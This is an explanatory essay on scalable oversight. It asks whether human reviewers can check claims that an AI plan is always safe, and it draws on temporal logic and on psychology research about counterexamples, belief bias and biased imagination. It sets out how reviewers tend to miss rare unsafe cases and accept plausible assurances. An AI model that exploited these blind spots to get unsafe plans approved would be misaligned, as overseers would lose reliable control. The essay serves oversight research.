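# Can Human Overseers Reliably Check Universal Safety Claims about AI Plans?

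## What does it mean to say that a plan is always safe?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. An AI system may write a program too long for anyone to read, or propose a course of action in a field its supervisor barely knows, and somebody still has to decide whether to reward the output in training or allow the action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. AISI says the field's methods aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Another AI model may help the person who rates the output, or two strong models may debate while a person decides who won. Both methods depend on that person's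 judgment.

Some of those verdicts are logically awkward because they make a claim about every way a plan could unfold, including ways nobody has thought of. For example, before an AI agent starts work on a hospital's records, its supervisor may have to confirm that it will never send patient data outside the hospital. People may face the same kind of question when they rate a proposed plan during training, or when they judge a debate between two models that has narrowed to a single point.

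### Plans, cases and counterexamples

Here, a plan is a description of what an AI system will do. Plans usually leave many details open, such as the order of some steps or the response to an obstacle. A case is one way the plan could unfold, with all the open details filled in. Computer scientists call this an execution, a run or a trace, and roboticists call it a trajectory. A universal claim is a claim about every case the plan allows, such as "the robot never enters the loading bay".

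Computer science has long held programs to this standard. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025), who won the Turing Award for his work on such programs, counts a program as correct only if every possible execution has the properties its designers want. He grants that this demand may look unreasonably strong. He would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time, and extensive testing can ensure this for many programs. Concurrent programs, which run several processes at once, are harder to test. The order of their operations can differ between runs even when the inputs are identical, so the number of possible executions is enormous and testing covers only a tiny fraction of them. A concurrent program that has worked for years can begin to fail often after a small change to the hardware or to another program on the same machine. An AI agent that works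 among people and other software is in much the same position, since it only partly controls the order of events.

Universal claims are far easier to refute than to prove. One counterexample, a case that the plan allows but in which the claim is false, refutes the claim, while even a thousand cases in which it holds do not prove it. The stock example in the philosophy of science is "all swans are white", which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, nobody can ever conclusively verify. Statements of existence, by contrast, are hard to refute, because failing to find a unicorn in one place leaves open that there is one somewhere else.

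If a plan has a finite number of cases, they can all be listed, at least in principle, whereas nobody has a complete list of swans, past and future. Someone who checked every case and found them all favourable would have proved that the plan is always safe. Until then, any unchecked case could be a counterexample.

### "Always", "never" and the operators G and F

"Always" and "never" are quantifiers, like "all" and "no", but it takes some care to say what they range over. In *Adverbs of quantification*, the philosopher David Lewis (1975) grouped "always" with "invariably" and "without exception", and found it too simple to say that such words range over times, which would make "always P" true if P is true at all times. For example, "The fog usually lifts before noon here" is about most days, and would make little sense as a claim about most moments.

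A claim that a plan is always safe covers every moment of every case the plan might face. For example, "the robot never enters the loading bay" means that the robot does not enter it at any moment in any case. It is easy to confuse checking every moment with checking every case. A supervisor who watches one simulated run from beginning to end has checked every moment of only one case.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, deals with the moments. Its two basic operators for the future have plain English readings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives as follows:

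- G means "it will always be the case that". G(the robot is outside the bay) is the statement that the robot stays outside the bay the whole time.
- F means "it will at some time be the case that". F(the robot is at the packing station) is the statement that the robot gets to the packing station sooner or later.

The philosopher Arthur Prior, who introduced these operators, had them cover only later moments. Lamport, who writes them as a box and a diamond, also includes the present. A safety claim needs Lamport's reading, because on Prior's, a robot that is in the bay now and leaves for good at the next instant satisfies the G statement above.

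"Never P" means "always not P", or G(not P). This is equivalent to not F(P), where F(P) means that P eventually happens. "Not always P" is a much weaker statement, F(not P), which means that P fails at least once. For example, a robot that is not always outside the bay is inside at some point, whereas a robot that is never outside the bay is always inside. A reviewer can therefore refute "the robot never enters the bay" by finding one case in which F(the robot is in the bay) is true.

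### A warehouse robot with 59,049 routes

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10 moves, and at each move it can turn left, turn right or go straight on. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of moves. If 59 of them take the robot into a loading bay where forklifts are working, the claim "the robot never enters the bay" is false, but only about one sequence in a thousand is a counterexample.

A reviewer tries to check the claim by imagining a few routes. Let p be the share of cases that are unsafe, and suppose for now that the reviewer picks cases at random. A single pick misses the unsafe cases with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one unsafe case is therefore

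1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 59/59,049 and n = 5, the chance of finding a problem is about 0.5%. A reviewer who imagines five routes will therefore find nothing wrong 99.5% of the time, even though the claim is false, compared with 100% of the time if it were true. Because five favourable cases are almost equally likely whether the claim is true or false, they provide almost no evidence that it is true.

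The reviewer would need roughly 3,000 picks for a 95% chance of finding an unsafe case, and could still miss a false claim. Proving a true claim this way would require checking all 59,049 routes, which at ten seconds each would take about 164 hours, or four working weeks. Ten more moves would raise the number of routes to about 3.5 billion. A computer could check the original 59,049 in moments, though machine checking has its own difficulties.

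The assumption that reviewers pick routes at random is also unrealistic, and it probably overstates their chance of finding an unsafe one. People think of what the robot would plausibly do, and plausible routes tend to resemble one another. Suppose that all 59 unsafe routes involve a pointless detour in which the robot doubles back on itself near the bay. A reviewer who imagines only sensible behaviour will never pick an unsafe route. For that reviewer p is zero and the formula gives zero for every n, so checking more routes of the same kind will not help.

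Suppose instead that a more suspicious reviewer wonders about detours and narrows the search to 600 odd-looking routes, which happen to include all 59 unsafe ones. Now p is almost 10%. Five picks have a 40% chance of finding an unsafe route, and 29 picks have a 95% chance. In this example, which cases the reviewer imagines matters far more than how many.

### Safety and liveness

"Safe" also has a technical meaning, narrower than the everyday one. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one must prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. *Lecture 3* of a University of Washington course on distributed systems summarizes them as "bad things never happen" and "good things eventually happen".

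Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all of its sequences belong to the set. The property is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has an identifiable point after which no continuation could satisfy the property. If the robot must never enter the bay, for example, entering it once violates the property, whatever the robot does later. For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. A robot that has not yet returned to its charger may still do so. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

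A reviewer who finds a violation of a safety property can point to the move at which it happens. But to refute "the robot eventually returns to its charger", the reviewer would have to show that the robot stays away forever, which no finite record of its movements can show. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty, because "the robot returns to its charger within 10 moves" is false if the robot has not returned by the end of the tenth move. The version with a deadline is therefore a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, even though it sounds like a promise that something good will happen.

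The everyday sense of "safe" covers both safety and liveness properties. A fire alarm that never rings is dangerous, but the requirement it breaks, that a fire eventually sets it off, is a liveness property. Safety properties alone also don't make a plan very useful. Lamport points out that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Similarly, a warehouse robot that stays at its dock all day never enters the loading bay. He recommends checking liveness partly for this reason. A formal description of a program can mistakenly rule out the very behaviours in which the program would violate a safety property. The description then passes the safety check, and the mistake may come to light only when a liveness check fails. A reviewer of an AI plan could be misled in the same way by a description that omits the cases in which the plan would be unsafe.

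### Verification and validation

A specification states the constraints on a system's behaviour, such as what the robot must and must not do. Verification checks whether the plan or system satisfies its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people want. For example, the robot's specification might require its wheels never to cross the painted line around the bay, and an engineer might prove that they never do. If the robot carries long pipes that stick out over the line, the plan has still passed verification, but the specification should have failed validation.

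Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from a software engineering standard in *STL*, a study of how people check rules for robots. They note that simulation or mathematical proof can often handle verification, whereas validation depends on human intentions and so needs people. They also cite the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to mistakes in carrying them out. If Leveson is right, preventing most of these accidents depends on validation rather than verification, the check that machines do best.

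Validating a specification means checking a universal claim, because a specification usually allows many trajectories and is valid only if every one of them is acceptable to the people it serves. Hurley and colleagues gave volunteers a simple version of this task. A robot moves on a grid and wins if it reaches a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. The volunteers saw a map and a specification written with G and F, each with a time interval attached, and had to decide whether the robot would win on every trajectory the specification allowed.

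In two of the three groups, volunteers also had to draw trajectories to support their answers. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one trajectory that obeyed the specification and lost. To answer "valid", they had to draw three that obeyed it and won. One losing trajectory proves that the specification is invalid, but three winning ones are not an exhaustive search, as Hurley and colleagues acknowledge. A volunteer who answered "valid" was therefore also claiming that every other trajectory that obeyed the specification would win.

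## Do people look for counterexamples before accepting that something must be true?

A reviewer checking whether a warehouse robot will never enter the loading bay has to decide whether that conclusion must be true if the premises in the plan are true. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision for more than a century, mostly with syllogisms, which are short arguments that combine two premises about "all", "some" or "no" members of a group. Very few of their experiments used "always" or "never", so it is unclear how far the results apply to claims about plans.

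### Building a model and trying to break it

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed an influential theory of how people judge such arguments. According to his mental model theory, people do not apply rules of logic to sentences. They imagine a possibility in which the premises are true, and inspect it. Each representation of a possibility is a mental model. A careful reasoner takes three steps:

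1. Build a mental model of the premises.
2. Read off a conclusion that is true in this model or, if someone has proposed a conclusion, check whether it is true there.
3. Search for another model, in which the premises are still true but the conclusion is false.

A model found at the third step is a counterexample that proves the conclusion does not follow. If no such model exists, the conclusion is valid, meaning it must be true whenever the premises are.

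If no nurses are smokers and some cyclists are smokers, it does not follow that some nurses are not cyclists. The easiest model to build has two nurses who don't smoke and two other people who cycle and smoke. Neither nurse cycles, so the conclusion is true in this model. It is still true in a second model, where one of the nurses also cycles, because the other does not. In a third model, both nurses cycle. The premises are still true, since neither nurse smokes and the original two cyclists still do, but the conclusion is false because every nurse is now a cyclist. Someone who stopped at the first or second model would have accepted the invalid conclusion. "Some cyclists are not nurses" does follow from the premises, because the cyclists who smoke cannot be nurses.

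Other psychologists, such as Lance Rips, hold that the mind has tacit rules of inference and uses them to look for a proof. Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning*, point out that on this rule theory, people call an argument invalid when they fail to find a proof, but can never be certain that they have looked everywhere. On the model theory, a single counterexample justifies the verdict "invalid". People are instead uncertain about the verdict "valid", which is the one a safety reviewer most needs to trust.

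### Evidence that people search, and evidence that they don't

*Reasoning about necessity and possibility* (Evans, Handley, Johnson-Laird and colleagues, 1999) tested the theory on 120 psychology undergraduates. They saw a premise such as "Some A are B" and a conclusion such as "Some B are not A", and judged either whether the conclusion had to be true or whether it could be true. A conclusion is possible if it holds in at least one case that fits the premise, and necessary only if it holds in all of them. People who check only one case can therefore be expected to accept too many conclusions as necessary.

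Students seem to look for counterexamples some of the time. Shape of Code's *Deciding whether a conclusion is possible or necessary* (2025), a post on a software engineering blog, gives pooled results in which students accepted as necessary 59% of the conclusions that were necessary, 38% of those that were merely possible and 8% of those that were impossible. The 38% figure is the one that matters for oversight, because a merely possible conclusion has a counterexample.

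Acceptance rates varied widely around the 38% average. When told that some A are B, students accepted that "All A are B" must be true only 3% of the time, but when told that some A are not B, they accepted that "Some B are A" must be true 70% of the time. The second error may come as much from how students read the premise as from a failure to look for counterexamples. Saying that some of the guests are not vegetarians usually implies that some of them are, and if the students read the premise that way, their conclusion follows.

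Students also accepted only 71% of the necessary conclusions as possible, even though anything that must be true can be true. Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni have since revised the theory, which may explain this result. *Mental models explain how people reason about possibilities* (Khemlani, 2024) summarizes the revised version, in which "it's possible that she hid" presupposes that she may not have hidden. People who use "possible" this way would hesitate to apply it to a necessary conclusion.

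Acceptance rates don't show whether people searched for counterexamples, so *Falsifying mental models* (Newstead, Handley and Buck, 1999) tried to observe the search. In one experiment, the researchers asked people which alternative conclusions they had considered while solving syllogisms. In three others, they asked for diagrams that fitted the premises. If people look for counterexamples, they should construct more models for syllogisms that need several than for those that need only one. They did not, and those who constructed more models were no more accurate overall. The researchers concluded that searching for counterexamples may not be a routine part of reasoning.

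Neth and Johnson-Laird found the opposite with a different task. They gave 20 Princeton undergraduates eight inferences about "more than half" of a group, asked them to think aloud and encouraged them to draw. In one problem, more than half of a group of visitors speak English, more than half speak French and more than half speak German. The students had to say whether at least one visitor must speak all three languages. The answer is no, though yes is tempting. Three visitors who each speak a different pair of the languages are a counterexample.

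The Princeton students in the experiment each produced at least one counterexample without being told to look for one. Where their remarks or drawings revealed their method, they used counterexamples more often than not. Neth and Johnson-Laird cite an earlier study of syllogisms, in which Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird found that people can search for counterexamples when an experimenter asks them to.

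The students were not especially good at it, though. Five of the eight inferences were invalid, so the 20 students judged 100 invalid inferences in total. They called 69 inferences invalid and were right about 62 of them, so they must have accepted the other 38 invalid ones. About 90% of their "invalid" verdicts were correct, but only 58% of their "valid" verdicts were. Some of that gap comes from the mix of problems. With equal numbers of valid and invalid inferences, the same error rates would give about 84% and 70%. The students often called an inference valid because they had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one. A reviewer who passes a plan after imagining a few routes is doing the same thing.

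Differences in the problems used may partly explain why one team found that people search for counterexamples and the other did not. Neth and Johnson-Laird suggest that some kinds of problem prompt a search more readily than others. They also suspect that people search more when they evaluate somebody else's conclusion than when they formulate their own. If so, that is mildly encouraging for oversight, because reviewers usually evaluate claims that somebody else has made.

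Serpell's (2011) thesis, *Necessity, Possibility and the Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning*, also found that whether people look for counterexamples varies with the material. The first experiment followed up the 1999 study by Evans and colleagues and found no sign of a search for counterexamples or alternative models. The second used transitive inferences (such as "Ann is taller than Beth, and Beth is taller than Cath") and found some evidence that people look for alternative models when asked what is possible. The third, with an improved training session, found strong evidence of a search, which depended on cognitive ability. Three further experiments with abstract and everyday "if" statements also found strong evidence of a search.

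Everyday knowledge helped in those last experiments. Suppose that if a van's brakes fail, it will be late. If the van is late, its brakes may not have failed, because traffic, a flat tyre or a slow driver could also have delayed it. Serpell found that people were more likely to think of alternative causes when they knew of many. A reviewer who knows little about the field in which an AI system is working has fewer alternatives to draw on.

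*Generating alternatives* (Newstead, Thompson and Handley, 2002) found that some people never consider more than their first mental model of a syllogism, while others do. The researchers measured this ability separately by asking people to represent the same pair of premises in different ways. An average error rate may therefore cover both reviewers who hardly search for counterexamples and reviewers who search fairly well.

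More recent data suggest that people also have trouble with the simpler question of what is possible. *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni, 2024) combined new experiments with earlier data on all 64 traditional pairs of premises. For each pair, 100 people marked the conclusions that had to be true, and another 50 marked those that could be true. They could also answer "none". On average, only 29% of the options the first group marked were correct. The second group made the opposite mistake and marked too few conclusions, about three per problem, when on average more than seven of the eight offered were possible.

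The two mistakes are related, because to notice a counterexample to "some nurses are not cyclists", a person has to notice that all nurses could be cyclists. People who overlook possibilities will think a conclusion must be true when it might not be. Language again explains part of the result, since only 13 of the 50 people in the second group said that "some" could include "all". Even so, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers marked only 3.5 possible conclusions per problem, compared with 2.7 for the rest.

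### Conclusions that sound true

The arguments so far have had neutral content, but reviewers usually have opinions about what they review. People tend to accept conclusions they already believe, whether or not the premises support them, which psychologists call belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the classic experiments. In one problem, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the proposed conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This argument has the same form as the one about the nurses and is equally invalid, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette, with some cheap cigarettes that are not addictive. But the conclusion is obviously true in real life. Swapping "addictive things" and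 "cigarettes" throughout gives an equally invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive.

The researchers paired valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In most conditions they embedded the premises in a short passage written like a current affairs article. Students had to assume that everything in it was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. They accepted these shares of the conclusions:

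| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed. Only 24 people took part, and the result was less extreme in the second experiment, which was larger and also varied the order of terms in the conclusion. Students still accepted about two thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions in the second and third experiments. The instructions for the third told them twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain their answers.

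Some of the students thought aloud, and their remarks suggest how the errors arose. They started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion in only about a quarter of cases. More often they began with the conclusion, and many never mentioned the premises. When a conclusion was believable but invalid, students who mentioned only the conclusion accepted it 73% of the time, and those who started from the premises still accepted it 54% of the time.

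People's beliefs affect their judgments of invalid arguments more than their judgments of valid ones. One explanation, selective scrutiny, is that people accept conclusions they believe and check the logic only when they doubt the conclusion. Another is that people misunderstand logical necessity, and think they can go by their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor contradict a conclusion. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) tested these explanations using only arguments whose premises either proved or contradicted the conclusion. Belief no longer had a larger effect on invalid arguments, which counts against selective scrutiny.

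Mental model theory can explain this result too, and three further experiments by the same team supported it. The team concluded that belief bias occurs because people build a model of the premises and stop searching if a believable conclusion fits it. In the cigarette example, the first model that comes to mind probably includes addictive things other than cigarettes. The conclusion is true in that model and in reality, so nothing prompts the reasoner to try another model.

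In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit proposed a rival account in which belief bias is a response bias, a change in how willing people are to say yes. In this account, a person forms an impression of each argument's strength and accepts the argument if that impression passes a threshold. If people lower the threshold for believable conclusions, they will accept more of them, both valid and invalid, without becoming worse at telling the two apart.

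Acceptance rates alone are not enough to decide between these accounts. In the second experiment, students accepted valid conclusions 49 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but only 20 points more often when they were believable. The smaller gap could mean that belief made them worse at logic, but it could also reflect a change in their threshold for accepting conclusions, because there is little room for a difference once people accept nearly everything. Researchers therefore also ask people how confident they are, which lets them estimate how well people distinguish valid from invalid conclusions at several thresholds.

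A later paper, *Necessity, possibility and belief* (Evans, Handley and Harper, 2001), found effects of belief that an interrupted search for counterexamples cannot fully explain. People were markedly more likely to reject unbelievable conclusions than abstract or neutral ones, and they accepted believable conclusions more often than neutral ones. They rejected unbelievable conclusions even when asked whether the conclusions were possible. A failure to look for counterexamples cannot explain those rejections, because a counterexample shows only that a conclusion is not necessary. People also seem somewhat reluctant to say yes to an unbelievable statement.

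Which account is right matters for reviewers. If belief ends the search for counterexamples early, a reviewer who expects an AI system to behave well will miss counterexamples that a sceptical colleague would find. If belief instead lowers the threshold for accepting a claim, both reviewers may be equally good at ranking plans by risk, but the trusting reviewer will approve more of the dangerous ones. Both accounts imply that a false assurance is harder to catch when it is plausible.

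People may at least sense when logic and belief conflict. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that their 157 participants were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* proposes that people process logic and belief in parallel and need time to resolve any conflict between them, which could explain such delays.

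### When the first model is itself wrong

Searching longer for counterexamples does little to help someone who has misunderstood what the premises allow. Johnson-Laird came across such errors while writing a program that implemented his theory. He thought one of its answers was a bug until he worked through the problem by hand and found that the program was right.

Yang and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *Illusions in quantified reasoning*, trace such errors to what they call the principle of truth. To reduce the load on memory, people represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. Suppose exactly one of two statements about a hand of cards is true: "there is no king" and "there is an ace". If the first is true, the second is false, so the hand has neither card. If the second is true, the first is false, so the hand has both. People tend instead to imagine one possibility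 with no king and another with an ace, leaving out what the false statement implies about the other card. A hand with an ace but no king therefore seems possible, even though it would make both statements true.

"Some" and "none" can produce the same illusion. Suppose that a box contains plastic beads, and that exactly one of these statements is true: "some of the plastic beads are not red" and "none of the plastic beads are red". It is impossible that none of the beads are red, because both statements would then be true. It seems possible because it is exactly what the second statement says. In two experiments with disjunctions of such statements, Yang and Johnson-Laird found that people judged impossible situations possible and possible ones impossible, although they did well on control problems with the same premises. *Illusions in modal reasoning* reports three more experiments in which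 people had illusions about what is possible.

When a plan contains exclusive alternatives, a reviewer could think an impossible case is possible, and may then reject a safe plan because of a counterexample that does not exist. The reviewer could also rule out a case that the plan allows, which is more dangerous because they would have no reason to look at it again.

### One possibility at a time, or a bet on what is likely

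Jonathan Evans, who took part in many of these experiments, came to doubt that people routinely search for counterexamples. Under his singularity principle, people consider one hypothetical possibility at a time, keep it as long as it seems satisfactory, and turn to another only if they find a reason to give it up. This fits the many conclusions wrongly judged necessary and Newstead, Handley and Buck's diagrams. It is also consistent with the Princeton students' results, if being asked to evaluate a doubtful conclusion gave them a reason to look further. Evans and Johnson-Laird agree that people can look for counterexamples, and disagree mainly about how often they do so without prompting. If Evans is right, the possibility people imagine first matters a great deal, because it may be the only one they consider.

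Chater and Oaksford (1999) make a more radical objection in *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning*. Most everyday conclusions are uncertain. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety can fly, then withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is an ostrich. Logic doesn't allow new information to overturn a conclusion, but probability theory does. Chater and Oaksford suggest that people reason in the laboratory as they do in everyday life, and that experimenters score their successful probabilistic reasoning as failed logic.

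Chater and Oaksford's model replaces the search for counterexamples with a few shortcuts. It ranks statements by how informative they are, or roughly how surprising they would be if true. Statements with "all" rank highest, followed by "most", "few", "some", "no" and, far below the rest, "some are not". The main shortcut is to give the conclusion the same form as the less informative premise. From "all nurses are graduates" and "some cyclists are nurses", this produces "some cyclists are graduates", which is valid. Under another rule, people's confidence in the conclusion depends only on how informative the more informative premise is. Chater and Oaksford assume that most people have no well-developed way of testing whether the conclusion is valid.

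The shortcut gives a wrong conclusion for the original premises about nurses. "No nurses are smokers" is less informative than "some cyclists are smokers", so the shortcut produces "no nurses are cyclists". This conclusion is invalid and also fails Chater and Oaksford's probabilistic standard, although they show that such exceptions are rare. The first mental model, in which nurses and cyclists are separate groups, leads to the same conclusion. Both theories therefore predict this mistake, but mental model theory explains it by people stopping their search for counterexamples too early, while the probabilistic theory says they never search for any.

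The case for the probabilistic account rests on its fit to the results of many earlier experiments and to two new ones with "most" and "few", which traditional syllogistic logic does not cover. Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni provide some indirect support. When they asked a third group of 49 people which conclusions were likely, the group marked 2.3 options per problem, almost the same as the 2.2 that the first group had marked as necessary. But the most common answers for "likely" and "necessary" matched on only 78% of the syllogisms, so people do not treat the two words as synonyms. The same data fit poorly with Johnson-Laird's theory. A program that implements the theory found 99% of the correct options in the necessity task, where people found 49%, and it did not reproduce their pattern of answers.

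Probabilistic reasoning may be sensible in daily life, as Chater and Oaksford argue, but it is the wrong way to check a claim that something never happens. About one route in a thousand took the warehouse robot into the loading bay. Someone who predicts that the robot will stay out of the bay on its next run will almost certainly be right, but would be wrong to conclude that it never enters. To avoid that mistake, they would need to consider the rare routes that are sensible to ignore when predicting a single run.

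### From "all" to "always"

Linguistics gives some reason to expect that people handle "always" much as they handle "all". In David Lewis's analysis, a sentence with "always" makes a claim about every case of some kind, and each case can involve several things. "A robot that meets a forklift always stops" is true if the robot stops in every encounter between a robot and a forklift. That is close in meaning to "every robot that meets a forklift stops", and a single robot that meets a forklift and drives on refutes both.

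"Every" comes with a noun that shows what it covers, as in "every route", whereas listeners often have to work out what "always" covers from context. "The robot always stops for people" could be about everyone who steps into its path, or only about people it detects. Emphasis can change the meaning too. "The robot always takes pallets to the dock" suggests that it takes nothing else there if the stress is on "pallets", and that it takes pallets nowhere else if the stress is on "dock". A pallet left in the corridor is a counterexample only to the second claim. Two equally careful reviewers could therefore read the same sentence and look for different counterexamples.

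Research on temporal reasoning supports part of the comparison. Schaeken, Johnson-Laird and d'Ydewalle (1996) gave people descriptions of events that used "before", "after" and "while". People found the problems harder when a description allowed more than one order of events, as mental model theory predicts. For instance, if a robot loads a box before it reports to base, and also charges before it reports, either loading or charging could come first. Plans often leave the order of steps open in this way. But the participants judged how two events were related in time, not whether something held at every moment of every possible sequence.

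People judging a claim about a plan may check every moment of one run and assume they have checked every case, a mistake that a claim about "all nurses" does not invite. No study appears to have tested whether people make this mistake, or whether belief bias is stronger or weaker for "always" than for "every". A simple test would be to give two groups the same plans and ask one group whether every route avoids the bay and the other whether the robot always avoids it. If the second group said yes to unsafe plans more often, error rates from experiments with "all" would underestimate how often people wrongly accept safety claims.

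## Which cases come to mind when people imagine how things could go?

When a reviewer imagines only a few ways a plan could unfold, their judgment depends heavily on which ones come to mind. Research on probability judgment suggests that people call up only a handful of instances, and research on imagination suggests that these tend to be common and good. Counterexamples to a safety claim are often neither common nor good, so if reviewers imagine plans in the same way, they will tend to overlook the cases that matter most, even when they try to think of several.

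### Judging from a handful of instances

According to sampling models of probability judgment, someone who wonders whether it will rain brings a few similar days to mind and estimates the chance of rain from how many were wet. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) points out that people can seldom calculate a probability, except for things like coins and dice, but can recall past cases or imagine hypothetical ones.

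Researchers can't directly count the instances a person brings to mind, but they can infer the number from how much the person's answers vary, because answers based on fewer instances vary more. If a person samples N days, each with probability p of being wet, the variance of their estimates is p(1 − p)/N. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues used this relationship to estimate N from four experiments in which people answered each question three times. Three experiments asked about the weather on a random day in England, and one asked about future events such as an early UK general election. The typical sample was about three to seven instances.

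An older method had produced much larger estimates of sample size for two of the experiments. When Sundh and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people whose sample sizes they knew, the older one overestimated by about 20 instances on average and the new one by less than one. Still, the estimate of three to seven depends on the assumption that people sample at all.

Someone who thinks only of dry days won't necessarily conclude that it never rains. In Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's model, people allow for their small sample by moving their estimate towards 50%. If k of the N days they think of are wet, they estimate the chance of rain as (k + b)/(N + 2b), where a larger b means a bigger adjustment. With the values of N and b that Sundh and colleagues found, a person who thought of no wet days would still put the chance of rain at 4% to 8%.

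By the same reasoning, a reviewer who cannot imagine the warehouse robot in the loading bay might still report a small risk if asked for a probability. The yes-or-no question "does it never enter?" doesn't let the reviewer express that doubt. The reviewer has to either treat a small probability as zero or reject nearly every plan, and these experiments don't show which people would do.

### The common and the good

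A small sample is a bigger problem if it is biased. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on how people choose which few of the countless possible actions to consider. By default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. According to the review, they do this because it helps them make decisions. Someone whose car has broken down on the way to the airport is better off thinking about taxis than about stealing a bicycle.

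Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated an earlier finding that people's first reaction is to treat immoral actions as impossible, although they realise on reflection that a person can do them.

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) measured how much averages and ideals each influence the first number people think of. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first number lay between the estimated average and the estimated ideal. The average had far more influence, with a weight of 0.77 in the statistical model against 0.18 for the ideal.

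The results for these everyday quantities didn't show whether goodness itself caused the shift, so the researchers invented a hobby called "flubbing". They told some of the 400 participants that flubbing for long was dangerous, and others that the more people flubbed, the healthier they were. Everyone then saw how long each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. The researchers then asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. Participants who thought flubbing was dangerous gave 34 on average and those who thought it was healthy gave 60, although both groups had seen the same range of amounts. In a follow-up experiment, irrelevant information about altitude had less effect than information about health.

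Bear and colleagues' best model multiplies how common an amount is by how good it is, so an amount has to be reasonably common and reasonably good to come to mind easily. That is bad news for anyone looking for a rare and harmful case. Suppose that one case in a hundred is harmful, and that harmful cases get a weight of 0.05 for goodness while harmless ones get 1. The weight of 0.05 is close to what the model gave the unhealthiest amounts of flubbing. The chance that any one imagined case is harmful is then

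(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005.

A reviewer who imagined five cases would think of a harmful one about 0.25% of the time, compared with about 5% for five cases picked at random. The fitted model also gives every amount a small extra chance of coming to mind, which would narrow the gap.

This result may not apply to oversight. The participants each gave a single number about a human hobby, whereas a reviewer imagines whole sequences of events involving a machine. The review by Phillips and colleagues is also about actions that people might take, rather than the outcomes of someone else's plan. The two groups' answers were 27 minutes apart when Bear and colleagues asked for the first number that came to mind, but only 9 minutes apart when they asked for the average time people had flubbed. A reviewer who deliberately estimates what will happen may therefore be less biased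 than one who relies on whatever comes to mind.

### "All ducks lay eggs"

If people judged a universal claim by its typical instances, they would accept some claims that they know to be false. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, found that they do. Linguists call a statement such as "ducks lay eggs" a generic. It expresses a generalization without saying how many ducks it covers, and it seems true although no male duck lays eggs. Adding "all" makes it false. In the first experiment, 56 people recruited online answered yes or no to statements of several kinds, with and without "all". They accepted these shares:

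| Kind of property | Example | Without "all" | With "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All normal members have it | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Only one sex has it | Ducks lay eggs | 85% | 51% |
| Common but incidental | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Rare but dangerous | Sharks attack swimmers | 77% | 14% |

People accepted about half of the false statements like "all ducks lay eggs", but very few of those like "all cars have radios". The error seems limited to properties people see as part of a thing's nature.

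The most obvious explanations are that people didn't know the facts or took "all ducks" to mean something narrower, such as all species of duck or all female ducks. Leslie and colleagues tested both explanations. When they told people how many ducks there are in the world, to make them think of every individual, acceptance fell to 30%. Another group paraphrased the statements, and hardly anyone mentioned species or females. More than a third of their paraphrases of "all" statements left out the "all", which made the statements generics.

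To test whether ignorance explained these answers, the researchers also asked 40 people about statements such as "male ducks lay eggs". When these questions came after the "all" statements, in 40% of trials people accepted the "all" statement while knowing that it had exceptions. When the questions came first, in 19% of trials people rejected statements such as "male ducks lay eggs" and a little later accepted ones such as "all ducks lay eggs". In a final experiment, 40 people compared each "all" statement with a true alternative, such as "some ducks do not lay eggs". For properties that only one sex has, they were on average almost evenly split between the two, though most people had a clear preference.

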